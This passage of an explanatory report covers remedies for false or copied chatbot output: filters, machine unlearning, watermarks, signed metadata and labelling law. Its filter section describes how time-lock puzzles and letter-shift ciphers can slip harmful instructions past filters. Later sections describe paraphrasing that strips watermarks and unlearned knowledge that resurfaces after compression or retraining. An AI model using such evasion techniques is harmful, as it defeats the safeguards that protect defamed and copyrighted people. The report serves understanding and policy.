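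Five accusations still get through the filter, or one in every 400 answers that name the physiotherapist. She would have to ask about 1,200 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The provider can test the filter far more easily by running several hundred versions of the accusation directly through it, along with harmless sentences about her.

### What a filter cannot detect

A better filter would reduce these errors, but in some situations no efficient filter can work. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this for both prompt filters and answer filters, assuming certain cryptographic tools are secure.

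The main tool is a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. One version requires squaring a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number each time. Each step depends on the previous result, so using more computers doesn't speed it up. The puzzle's maker can take a shortcut because they know the large number's two prime factors.

Ball and colleagues use such puzzles to hide instructions in ordinary prompts. A sender can phrase a request in many natural ways, and can choose among them so that the choices encode a puzzle. A model built for the purpose recovers the puzzle, solves it and follows the harmful instruction inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model does not have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot tell the prompt from an ordinary one. A provider could give the filter as much computing power as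 the model, but that would be expensive, and someone would then have to make sure the filter itself was trustworthy.

The result for answer filters is stronger in one respect, because it holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. For any model, there is another model that runs about as fast and gives harmful answers that no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's answers. A filter that rewrites prompts instead of rejecting them has a similar weakness. Some watermarks, which are hidden signals in generated text, are designed to survive editing, and a hidden instruction could survive the filter's rewriting in the same way.

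These theorems show that such models can exist, but not that ChatGPT is one of them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their constructions are contrived, but say that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses lead to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that thieves used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

The theorems are not much of a problem for the physiotherapist, because nobody is hiding the accusation from the filter, and a sentence that accuses her of fraud in plain French is easy to recognize. Ball and colleagues point out that output filtering is straightforward when it is easy to tell that an answer is harmful. The theorems are more relevant when a user is trying to get something past the filter. For example, someone who wants a free copy of her guide could ask the chatbot to replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet,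 then reverse the change themselves. If the provider adds a check for that code, the user can switch to another.

A filter normally runs on the provider's servers, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter, much as developers who used OpenAI's API never encountered the block on Hood's name. The developer can publish a filter alongside the model but has no technical way to make anyone use it. The small health company that built its clinic finder on an open-weight model would have to install the filter itself and keep the list of false claims current. To remove the accusation from every downloaded copy, the developer has to change the parameters before releasing them.

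## Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning refers to methods intended to remove information from a trained model. They should suit the carpenter's case better than the physiotherapist's, because his theft conviction may well be in the training data, whereas her fraud conviction may have been made up by the model.

### Removing data or suppressing answers

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims of machine unlearning: removal, which eliminates the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters, and suppression, which makes chosen content less likely to appear in the model's answers. Most unlearning methods for generative AI only suppress content.

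Suppose the training data includes a 2003 newspaper report about the carpenter's theft. The developer can remove the data by deleting the report and training a new model. It can instead suppress the fact by giving the existing model extra training so that it stops mentioning the theft, but the fact may still be in the parameters. Suppression would probably not satisfy a law that requires removal, though whether the GDPR requires removal is disputed. The physiotherapist mostly cares about what her patients read, so suppression would be enough for her if it worked reliably.

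When the developer suppresses information with an output filter, the filter needs some record of the theft to recognize an answer that mentions it. The provider therefore has to keep the information that the carpenter wants it to forget.

### Retraining all or part of a model

The surest way to remove a document's influence is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers often call this the "gold standard", a phrase that Bogen and colleagues keep in quotation marks because retraining guarantees less than the phrase suggests. Retraining is also extremely expensive, and the developer still has to decide what to delete. A newspaper report about the carpenter's trial is an obvious choice, but a page from a long history of the local court that mentions him in one line is a less clear case.

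In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training to get the same guarantee with less computation. The developer splits the training data into separate shards and trains a model on each. To answer a question, it combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. To delete a document on request, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

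Suppose training on all the data costs $10 million and the developer uses 20 equal shards, so each model costs $500,000. Removing the newspaper report then costs $500,000 instead of $10 million. The developer can reduce this further by dividing each shard into ten slices, training in ten stages that each add one slice, and saving a copy of the model before each stage. If the report is in the seventh slice, the developer restarts from the copy saved before that slice was added and repeats only the last four stages. If every stage costs the same, that comes to $200,000.

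The savings shrink as requests accumulate. If *r* requests concern documents in randomly chosen shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is 20 × (1 − 0.95ʳ). The next table ignores slicing and assumes the developer handles all requests together.

| Requests in one batch | Shards to retrain, on average | Cost | Cost of full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.5 million | $10 million |
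| 5 | 4.5 | $2.3 million | $10 million |
| 20 | 12.8 | $6.4 million | $10 million |
| 60 | 19.1 | $9.5 million | $10 million |

Bourtoule and colleagues observed that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than three deletion requests per shard. In their experiments with 20 shards of 50 slices each, their sharding method, SISA, handled eight requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a simple dataset of purchases, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image recognition task, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but sharding cannot remove anything that the earlier model learned.

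SISA is harder still to use with a large language model. The developer has to shard the data before training, so it cannot apply SISA to an existing model. Each of the 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of the text, and the provider would have to run all of them to produce each token. If three other websites had copied the newspaper report, the report and its copies might be in four different shards. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats SISA as an inspiration for future work.

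*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a newer design that also keeps data separate. Each data owner trains a component called an expert on its own data and contributes the expert's parameters instead of the data. The developer could presumably drop an expert if its owner withdrew. This would suit a newspaper publisher better than the carpenter, who doesn't own the pages that mention him. The experts can also leak training data. In one test, researchers extracted 0.7% of a mathematics dataset from the combined model, compared with 1.6% from an ordinary model trained on the same data.

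### Training an existing model to forget

Most developers would rather adjust the model they have. They collect examples of what it should forget, called the forget set, and examples of what it should still know, called the retain set. They then train the model to do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set. In the form that Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) give in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, the training looks for the parameters that make this sum as small as possible:

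*F*(θ) + λ*R*(θ)

- θ (theta) stands for all the model's parameters.
- *F*(θ) is the forget loss. In the simplest version, it is the average of log Pr(*y* | *x*) over the forget set, where *x* is a prompt, *y* is the continuation to forget, and Pr(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to *y* after *x*.
- *R*(θ) is the retain loss. It rises when the model predicts the retain set less well or, in another version, when its predictions on the retain set drift away from those of the original model.
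- λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets how much the retain set counts compared with the forget set.

Ordinary training minimizes −log Pr(*y* | *x*), so making *F* smaller raises the ordinary loss on the forget set, which is why this simplest version is called gradient ascent. It has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. Training for too long damages the model's other abilities.

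Preference-based unlearning methods push the model away from a text less strongly as the text becomes less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the text to be forgotten as an answer to avoid and compares its current probability with its probability under the original model. With a typical NPO setting (β = 0.1), the push on a 100-token passage falls to about 2% of its initial strength once each token has become 37% less likely. On a 10-token sentence, the same drop per token leaves 77% of the push. A variant called SimNPO avoids this dependence on length by dividing the text's log-probability by its number of tokens and dropping the comparison with the original model.

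Representation-based methods change the numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. The best known, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes these numbers in a different direction when the model reads text from the forget set and is designed to keep them unchanged for the retain set. This affects both how the model processes a topic and how likely it is to produce particular words.

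Di Gennaro and colleagues add a rule for when to stop. Their method checks whether the model still strongly prefers each token of the forgotten text to the most likely alternatives, and stops when this is no longer true for most tokens. If the model gives the original token a probability of at most 50% at 40 of the 50 positions in a passage, the probability of reproducing the whole passage exactly is at most 0.5⁴⁰, which is less than one in a trillion. This bound would reassure the author of an exercise guide, but it would help the carpenter less because it does not cover paraphrases, and any wording of his conviction does the same harm.

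### How researchers test forgetting

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), one of the two benchmarks that dominate this research, contains 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, 20 for each. As Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, researchers first train a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors don't exist, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else.

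MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-way Evaluation) tests unlearning on BBC news articles and the *Harry Potter* books. Researchers give the model the opening of a passage to see whether it continues the text word for word, and ask questions to see whether it still knows the content. They also test what it knows about the retain set, and whether an attacker could tell that the forgotten text had been in its training data.

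Both benchmarks compare the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the forget set. If the two behave alike, the unlearning has worked as far as the test can show. Researchers can make this comparison because they only need to repeat a short final round of training on a small model. A company with a commercial chatbot has no version trained without the carpenter, and building one would cost as much as the full retraining it wanted to avoid.

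A low score on the forget set can also mean that the method has broken the model. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) applied gradient ascent without a retain loss to a model trained on the BBC articles. The model then scored zero on knowledge of both the forget set and the retain set. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) warn of the same problem in models that handle both images and text, and add that different measures can rank the same models differently.

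Even a model that still works may retain information it no longer states. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 public models, each treated with one of eight unlearning methods on TOFU. They asked the models about the forgotten authors and, when an answer omitted the author's name, checked for it in the model's intermediate calculations. They counted a name as accessible if any part of it was among the ten tokens the calculations most favored.

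After unlearning, the names were more accessible in 85% of the models than in a model that had never seen the authors, and the difference was statistically significant in 73%. The results depended heavily on the unlearning method. With NPO, 46% of the models exceeded that baseline. All of the models trained to answer that they didn't know exceeded it, and in the typical model in that group, the names were as accessible as before unlearning.

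Models tended to recover their knowledge faster with further training when the names were more accessible. The measure did not predict which facts would come back, so the carpenter could not use it to check whether his conviction would. It also stopped being useful once the researchers trained models to lower their scores on it. The scores fell, but more of the information came back afterward, which suggests that the training had hidden it from the audit.

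### Rounding can undo the change

Before running a model, companies often compress it by storing its parameters less precisely. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The small health company with the clinic finder would have good reason to choose the smaller version.

Compression rounds each parameter to the nearest of a few permitted values. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has changed a parameter from 0.52 to 0.54. Both round to 0.5, so the change disappears. A change from 0.54 to 0.56 would survive because those values round to 0.5 and 0.6. But unlearning usually makes much smaller changes, to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and smaller changes are less likely to survive rounding.

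Mishra and Mehreen measured how far the parameters moved when a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters unlearned BBC articles. The average change was 0.00003, while the gap between permitted values at 4 bits was 0.268. A change that small crosses a rounding boundary in only about one parameter in 9,000. After rounding, more than 99.9% of the parameters had the same value as in the original model rounded the same way.

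The model's score for continuing the articles word for word rose from 0 to 24.4 out of 100, while the original model scored 36.2 after its parameters were rounded. Some of the forgetting therefore survived, perhaps because the compression software used finer steps for small groups of parameters than the calculation assumed. Mishra and Mehreen also designed a remedy, but it lowered the score only to 24.2 at best.

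Other researchers have found the same effect. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that unlearned models kept an average of 13% of the original model's memory of the BBC articles before 4-bit rounding and 54% afterward.

In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested a newer model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on TOFU. They did the unlearning in an adapter, a small set of parameters added to an otherwise unchanged model, and simulated rounding on the adapter. The next table shows some of their results from a single run of each method. The last row is a method they designed to withstand rounding.

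| Method | Accuracy on the forget set before rounding | After 4-bit rounding | Accuracy on the retain set before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 26.2% | 52.1% |
| GradDiff, which adds a retain loss | 0.8% | 15.1% | 51.0% |
| SalUn, which changes only influential parameters | 1.1% | 5.1% | 54.1% |
| DurableUn-SAF | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

GradDiff made the model forget the most before rounding, but the forgotten knowledge also recovered by the largest factor, so a good result on the uncompressed model did not predict one on the compressed model. SalUn's 5.1% was lucky, since it averaged 10% over three runs with the same settings. With Khan and Sohel's own method, the forgetting lasted through rounding, but the model answered only 4.5% of the retain questions correctly. That is hardly better than its score on the questions it was supposed to forget, so it had lost most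 of the knowledge the test measures.

The effect depends on how the company compresses the model. When Khan and Sohel merged the adapter into the model before rounding, the forgotten answers did not return. This is consistent with *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), in which Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues trained adapters with a much higher learning rate than usual so that the changes were large enough to survive rounding after the merge.

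Abitante and colleagues tested this on Llama 2. One version of NPO, applied to the *Harry Potter* books, scored 58.1 for retained knowledge after 4-bit rounding, compared with 50.2 for ordinary unlearning. With a version of gradient ascent, the scores for remembering the books stayed close to zero. Resistance to rounding therefore doesn't always reduce retained knowledge as much as it did for Khan and Sohel.

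Wang and colleagues instead simulated rounding during unlearning and changed only the layers that mattered most for the forget set. With gradient ascent and a retain loss, rounding raised the model's score for knowledge of the forgotten BBC articles from 28.9 to 50.1, and their method brought it down to 28.3. The rounded model's score for retained knowledge was 32.8 with their method and 47.7 without it. Most of that gap came from the unlearning itself, since retained knowledge had been only 34.2 before rounding and recovered when rounding undid the forgetting. The method reduced word-for-word copying much less, lowering that score from 25.0 to 21.1.

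With *KUDA* (2026), a representation-based method, 4-bit and 8-bit rounding also did not consistently recover the forgotten knowledge. The 4-bit version was somewhat less useful, but rounding often reduces usefulness.

### Further training and rephrased questions

A company that downloads a model usually trains it further for its own purpose. This can bring back forgotten information even if the new training data doesn't contain it.

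Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, investigated which kinds of harmless data do this. They trained Llama 2 to forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then trained it further on one of two sets of questions. One set asked for details about the forgotten authors other than their names, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the questions the model was supposed to have forgotten. They then asked the model for the forgotten names.

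Training on similarly worded questions about other authors restored more of the names than training on facts about the forgotten authors did. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the facts restored none, while a few updates on the questions restored some. With SCRUB, another unlearning method, the questions restored all of them. Yoon and colleagues also repeated an earlier test on *Harry Potter* and found that meaningless filler text restored about as much as descriptions of the characters did.

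The health company could easily cause this by accident if it trained its clinic finder on thousands of questions like "Which physiotherapist practices at this address?" The repeated sentence form might restore facts about people that the developer had made the model forget, even if none of the questions mentioned those people. Yoon and colleagues reduced recovery by rewriting the forget set in many different sentence forms before unlearning. This also made forgetting faster and did less damage to the rest of the model, so developers have little reason to skip it.

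Users can sometimes recover forgotten information without further training the model. Gupta and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Several easily passed the standard TOFU test, scoring above 0.91 out of 1 for resemblance to a model that had never seen the forgotten authors. But rephrased and adversarial questions still drew out some of the forgotten information in 72.8% to 84.3% of responses, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% before unlearning.

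These figures probably overstate the problem. Gupta and colleagues counted a response as a leak if an automated judge scored it above 0.2 out of 1, and people who checked ten responses agreed with the judge on seven. The test also covered only two invented authors. When the researchers changed only the language of the original questions, 2.95% of responses leaked. So a customer who asks about the carpenter in German may not learn about the theft, but someone determined to find it still could.

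*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey from January, still lists guaranteeing that a model has forgotten something and applying unlearning to the largest models as open problems. Unlearning may be easier in one respect with larger models. Di Gennaro and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models forgot roughly as much as smaller ones and kept more of their other knowledge.

### When perfect removal does not help

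Even if the developer retrains its model from scratch without any document that mentions the carpenter's theft, the chatbot may still tell a customer about it, because removing data from the parameters does not stop the model from repeating text it is given. If the customer pastes in the old newspaper report and asks for a summary, the model will repeat the conviction. The same can happen if the product searches the web and retrieves the report.

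A model can also infer removed information from the data that remains. Bogen and colleagues imagine a person whose records the developer has removed, while records of similar people remain. A user who enters that person's address and other public details could get a correct guess about the person's health. A model that has learned how phone numbers work can also produce a number that was in none of its remaining training data.

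Their most concrete example is CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers used only pictures with Creative Commons licenses. The training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did contain people's holiday photographs from places like Disney World. CommonCanvas can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse when a user asks for one. To prevent this by removing training data, the developers would have to delete the holiday photographs, and perhaps pictures of other cartoon mice.

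Removal is least useful against an invented claim, like Copilot's about Martin Bernklau, because there is no document to delete. A developer could instead write out the false claim and use it as the forget set. For the physiotherapist, the forget set might include "A court convicted her of insurance fraud" and many variations, with accurate descriptions of her practice in the retain set. This is suppression, because the training data never contained the claim. Similarly, noyb asked for further training to make ChatGPT accurate about Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

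Nobody can tell from the benchmark results how well this would work, because TOFU and MUSE test only information the model learned from documents. The developer would need to cover enough different wordings of the false claim. The training might also make the model less likely to state that no court has convicted her, because that true sentence shares most of its words with the false one. Even if the training succeeded, the model could invent a different crime.

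### Deleting the whole model

A regulator or court can order a company to delete a model, which avoids the question of what the model has unlearned. Bogen and colleagues call this algorithmic disgorgement or, in copyright cases, model destruction.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used this remedy several times. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in a settlement to destroy any algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without parental permission. In 2023 an order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its stores' facial recognition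 system and any algorithms developed from them, and banned it from using such technology for surveillance for five years.

In all three cases, the FTC objected to how the company had collected or used people's data. Deleting the algorithms stopped the company from benefiting from that data. The systems also had narrow purposes, so the public lost little when they were deleted.

A general-purpose chatbot learns from an enormous number of people's text and serves millions of users. Bogen and colleagues consider deleting an entire model at one person's request an extreme and over-broad reading of the right to erasure. A novelist whose whole book is stored in the model's parameters might have a better case, since US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. But destroying the model would also end its lawful uses, and a court would have to decide whether that was proportionate when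 the developer could instead pay damages or block the passages from its output.

Deleting a model is easier to verify than making it forget, because an inspector can look for remaining copies of a file without testing what the model can still output. But an order against the developer cannot recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it. The developer could also lawfully train a replacement, and if it invented the same conviction, the physiotherapist would have to complain again.

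## Watermarks, signed metadata and source records

Suppose the patient copies the chatbot's answer about the physiotherapist into a local forum without naming its source. The physiotherapist can ask the forum to remove the post. To stop the chatbot from repeating the accusation, she first has to find out which company's model generated it, and that company may deny that its model did. Provenance, or evidence of where content came from, can help answer this question and two others.

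| Question | Evidence | Victim of defamation | Copyright owner | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which system made this? | A watermark or the provider's log | Finds the company to complain to | Finds out whose model copied the work | Can link the text to the defendant |
| Has anyone changed the file? | Signed metadata | Can expose a doctored picture | Can support a claim to an original photograph | Can check an exhibit |
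| Which sources lie behind it? | Cited pages or a search of the training data | May find a page to take down | May learn that a developer trained on the work | Gets evidence of copying, but rarely proof of cause |

### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words that readers don't notice but software can measure. The best-known method comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) and changes how the software picks each token:

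1. The software feeds a secret key and the preceding token or tokens into a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into an apparently random number.
2. It uses this number to divide the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. Anyone with the key can recreate the lists.
3. It adds a bonus, δ (delta), to the model's score for every green token, then draws the next token as usual.
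4. It repeats these steps with new lists for the token after that.

If green tokens had half the total probability before the bonus, a δ of 2 raises their share to 88%. The bonus makes little difference when the model is almost certain of the next token. A larger δ makes the watermark stronger but the writing worse, as *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains.

To test a text, the detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the standard test, which in simpler notation is:

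*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

- *T* is the number of tokens in the text.
- *G* is the number of green tokens among them.
- γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on each green list.
- *z* is the number of standard deviations by which *G* exceeds the count expected by chance.

If the answer has 200 tokens and γ is 0.5, about 100 of them would be green by chance. With 130 green tokens, *z* is 30/√50, or 4.2. A detector with a threshold of 4 would report a watermark, and an ordinary text would reach that threshold only about once in 30,000 tests. If someone rewrites the answer and only 115 green tokens remain, *z* falls to 2.1 and the detector does not report a watermark.

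The test needs the key and γ, but not the model or δ, so a provider could give a regulator a working detector without handing over its model.

The forum post might quote only the sentence "A court convicted her of insurance fraud", which is about eight tokens long. When γ is 0.5, the highest possible *z* is √*T*, or about 2.8 for eight tokens. A text of fewer than 16 tokens cannot reach a threshold of 4, even if every token is green.

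The watermark is also weak when a model recites something it has memorized. Suppose the model gives the next token of the physiotherapist's exercise guide a probability of 99%, and that token is red. A δ of 2 lowers the probability only to about 93%, even if every alternative is green. The recited passage will therefore have close to the number of green tokens expected by chance. She can still prove the copying by comparing the passage with her guide, but she can't tell from the comparison whose model produced the passage.

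A court should be cautious about the calculated odds that a watermark detector will raise a false alarm. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the *z* test wrongly flagged 56 of 500 texts in one setting and 12 of 500 in another, more than the theory predicts. The test assumes that scores are normally distributed, which is only an approximation. An expert witness could calculate the exact binomial probability instead, and should also report how often the detector flags ordinary texts of the same kind.

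Even a correct result doesn't show whether the accusation came from the patient or the chatbot. If the patient had asked the chatbot to write a post claiming that the physiotherapist was a fraudster, the watermark would look the same. The court would also need to see the prompt.

### What rewriting does to a watermark

Two papers measure how many watermarked texts a detector still recognizes after another language model paraphrases them. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *OpenMarkX* (2025) tests OpenMark, a watermark for open-source models.

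| Watermark | Rewriting | Texts still detected |
|---|---|---|
| *WoE Wrote It?*, on the model OLMoE | One paraphrase | 34.9% |
| *WoE Wrote It?*, on a DeepSeek model | One paraphrase | 57.0% |
| OpenMark | One paraphrase | 32% |
| OpenMark | Three paraphrases in a row | 17% |
| OpenMark | Best of eight attempts by someone who has the detector | 3% |

The paraphrases in *WoE Wrote It?* kept most of the meaning. They scored 0.63 for similarity to the originals, on a scale from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. Two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13. A paraphrased accusation would therefore probably harm the physiotherapist as much as the original.

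Both papers also used fairly lenient thresholds, with a measured or target false positive rate of about 1%. At that rate, a forum that checked 10,000 posts written by people would get about 100 false alarms. A court would presumably want a stricter threshold, which would catch fewer of the paraphrased texts.

These results matter less if the patient pasted the answer straight into the forum, as most people probably would, than if someone is trying to hide where the text came from. Someone hiding the source could also use an open-weight model and skip the watermarking step, because the green-list method works in the software that draws the tokens, not in the model's parameters. Methods like OpenMark address this problem, but paraphrasing still removes most of the signal.

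### Signed metadata

Pictures and videos can carry a record of their origin inside the file. Suppose someone uses an image generator to make a picture of the physiotherapist leaving a courthouse in handcuffs. If the generator follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, it attaches a record of which system made the picture and when. It also computes a hash of the picture, a short number that changes if anyone alters the picture, and signs the record and the hash with a private key. The US Department of Defense's *Content Credentials* calls such records "Content Credentials".

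Software can later check the signature and compute the hash again. If someone has changed the date in the record, the signature check fails. If someone has retouched the picture, the hash no longer matches. But if someone deletes the whole record, nothing in the picture shows that it ever had one.

Files often lose their metadata without any intent to deceive. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* points out that copying, reformatting or re-uploading a file can remove it. Platforms usually shrink and compress uploaded pictures, and the software may write a new file without the old record. Taking a screenshot also loses the record. A platform could preserve the record and add a signed note of its own changes, but it would have to build its upload system to do so.

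A valid signature would therefore be good evidence that the picture came from a particular generator, but a missing one proves nothing. A signature also doesn't show that the contents are true, since a generator can sign a picture of an arrest that never happened.

The physiotherapist's forum post has no metadata, because text pasted into a web form is only a sequence of characters. But if chatbots let users download a signed copy of a conversation, the patient could give one to the physiotherapist, and the provider would find it harder to dispute than a screenshot.

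### Whether platforms show the labels

In October 2025 the online publication Indicator tested Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labeled only videos made with its own tool. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally. In the same month the Washington Post tested videos from OpenAI's Sora, which carry Content Credentials, and concluded that the industry was not using the standard.

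A second audit in March 2026 used more than 200 images and videos. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. Labeling depended on the tool that made the content, the device that uploaded it and the platform that received it.

Labels can work when the generator and the platform use the same signals. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled every image and video from OpenAI's models. Instagram recognized some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Meta's tool had marked its images with a different kind of metadata, an IPTC standard.

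All of this content came from well-known generators, and nobody was trying to hide its origin. Someone who wanted to pass off the handcuffs picture as real could remove the metadata or use a generator that doesn't add any.

### Tracing an answer to its training data

Knowing which model wrote an accusation doesn't explain where the model got it. If the accusation came from a page the product retrieved, the cited links may show this, though cited pages don't always support the claim beside them. If it didn't, an investigator has to search the training data.

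*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for passages that match a model's answer. The tool uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. Because the list is sorted, the software can find a phrase by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeating. For a trillion positions, this takes about 40 steps.

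The tool looks for the longest exact matches, then ranks the documents that contain them, using a standard search formula that gives more weight to rare words. This works only if the investigator has the training data. Liu and colleagues work mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data for its OLMo models, but most commercial developers keep theirs private.

Exact matching also fails when the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than another method on excerpts of 7 tokens, but on excerpts longer than 15 tokens it trailed by 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points on a measure of how highly each method ranked the true source. Each changed name had broken a long match into short ones that many documents shared. A chatbot that paraphrased the blogger's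 post would probably cause the same problem.

Suppose the physiotherapist gets access to the training data and searches for "convicted of insurance fraud". She might find thousands of news reports about other people. Even if she also found the blogger's post, the model could have learned the accusation from another site that copied it, or combined her name with a phrase from the news reports. A search for the crimes that Copilot falsely attributed to the journalist Martin Bernklau could lead to his own court reports, which were about other people's crimes.

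To prove that the post caused the accusation, the developer would have to train a second model without the post and compare how often the accusation appears in each model's output. Few courts would order such an expensive experiment for one complaint. A search that finds no match doesn't rule out the post as the source, since the model may have changed its wording.

Copyright owners are in a better position because a long match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the chatbot reproduces two distinctive pages of her exercise guide, she hardly needs an experiment to show that the model learned them from the guide or a copy of it, and she doesn't need to know which copy.

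She could prepare for a dispute by watermarking the guide before she publishes it. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes how a language model can paraphrase a text piece by piece while favoring green tokens. A model trained on the result may then slightly favor those tokens too, an effect that *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* calls radioactivity. This could reveal that a developer used the guide even if the chatbot never recites it. But one short guide among trillions of tokens may leave too faint a trace to detect, and she would have to accept a machine's rewording of her instructions.

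### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. California and China also have labeling laws, and the three laws differ most in how they treat ordinary text.

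| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, amended 30 September | 1 September 2025 |
| Pictures, audio and video | Machine-readable mark | Hidden record | Visible label and hidden record |
| Chatbot text | Machine-readable mark | Not covered | Visible label |

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can comply with the EU rules. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. Signatories must put both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on pictures, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs. According to IPTC (2026), only C2PA's technology meets the Code's criteria for signed metadata.

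For pasted text, the Code accepts a watermark alone and exempts very short passages. Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, although Bontcheva and colleagues concede that watermarks may be less reliable at that length than in very long text. The physiotherapist's 200-token example is therefore at this threshold, and the accusation on its own is probably exempt.

Signatories must also offer a free detector, but for free-form text they may restrict access to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, police, journalists, researchers and civil society groups. The physiotherapist might have to ask a journalist or a group like noyb to run the test for her. Whoever runs it can download a signed result that includes the time and a hash of the text, and she could give that result to a court.

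The Code encourages companies to name themselves in the metadata but does not require it. Each company has to provide a detector for its own marks, so a positive result should still identify the company, but for now she might have to get someone to try every company's detector. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example by building a shared detector or a standard way to pass queries between them.

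A log of past answers would work better than a watermark for short sentences, because the provider could look up the exact text. The Code makes logging optional. It requires signatories to limit how long they keep the logs and to give users control over what goes into them.

California requires more identifying detail, though not for text. Under the version of the AI Transparency Act that took effect on 30 September 2026, the hidden record must include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the amendment removed both an exemption for systems with up to a million monthly users and a duty to offer users a visible label. State authorities can seek $5,000 per violation for each day it lasts, but victims cannot sue under the act, according to Morgan Lewis' *New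 California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

The California act also sets deadlines for fixing problems along the supply chain. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has altered the provider's system so that it breaks the rules, the provider has 72 hours to end the license or notify the licensee. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report back. A similar chain of notices could pass the physiotherapist's report of a false claim from a model's developer to the small health company with the clinic finder, but the act's chain covers only missing disclosures.

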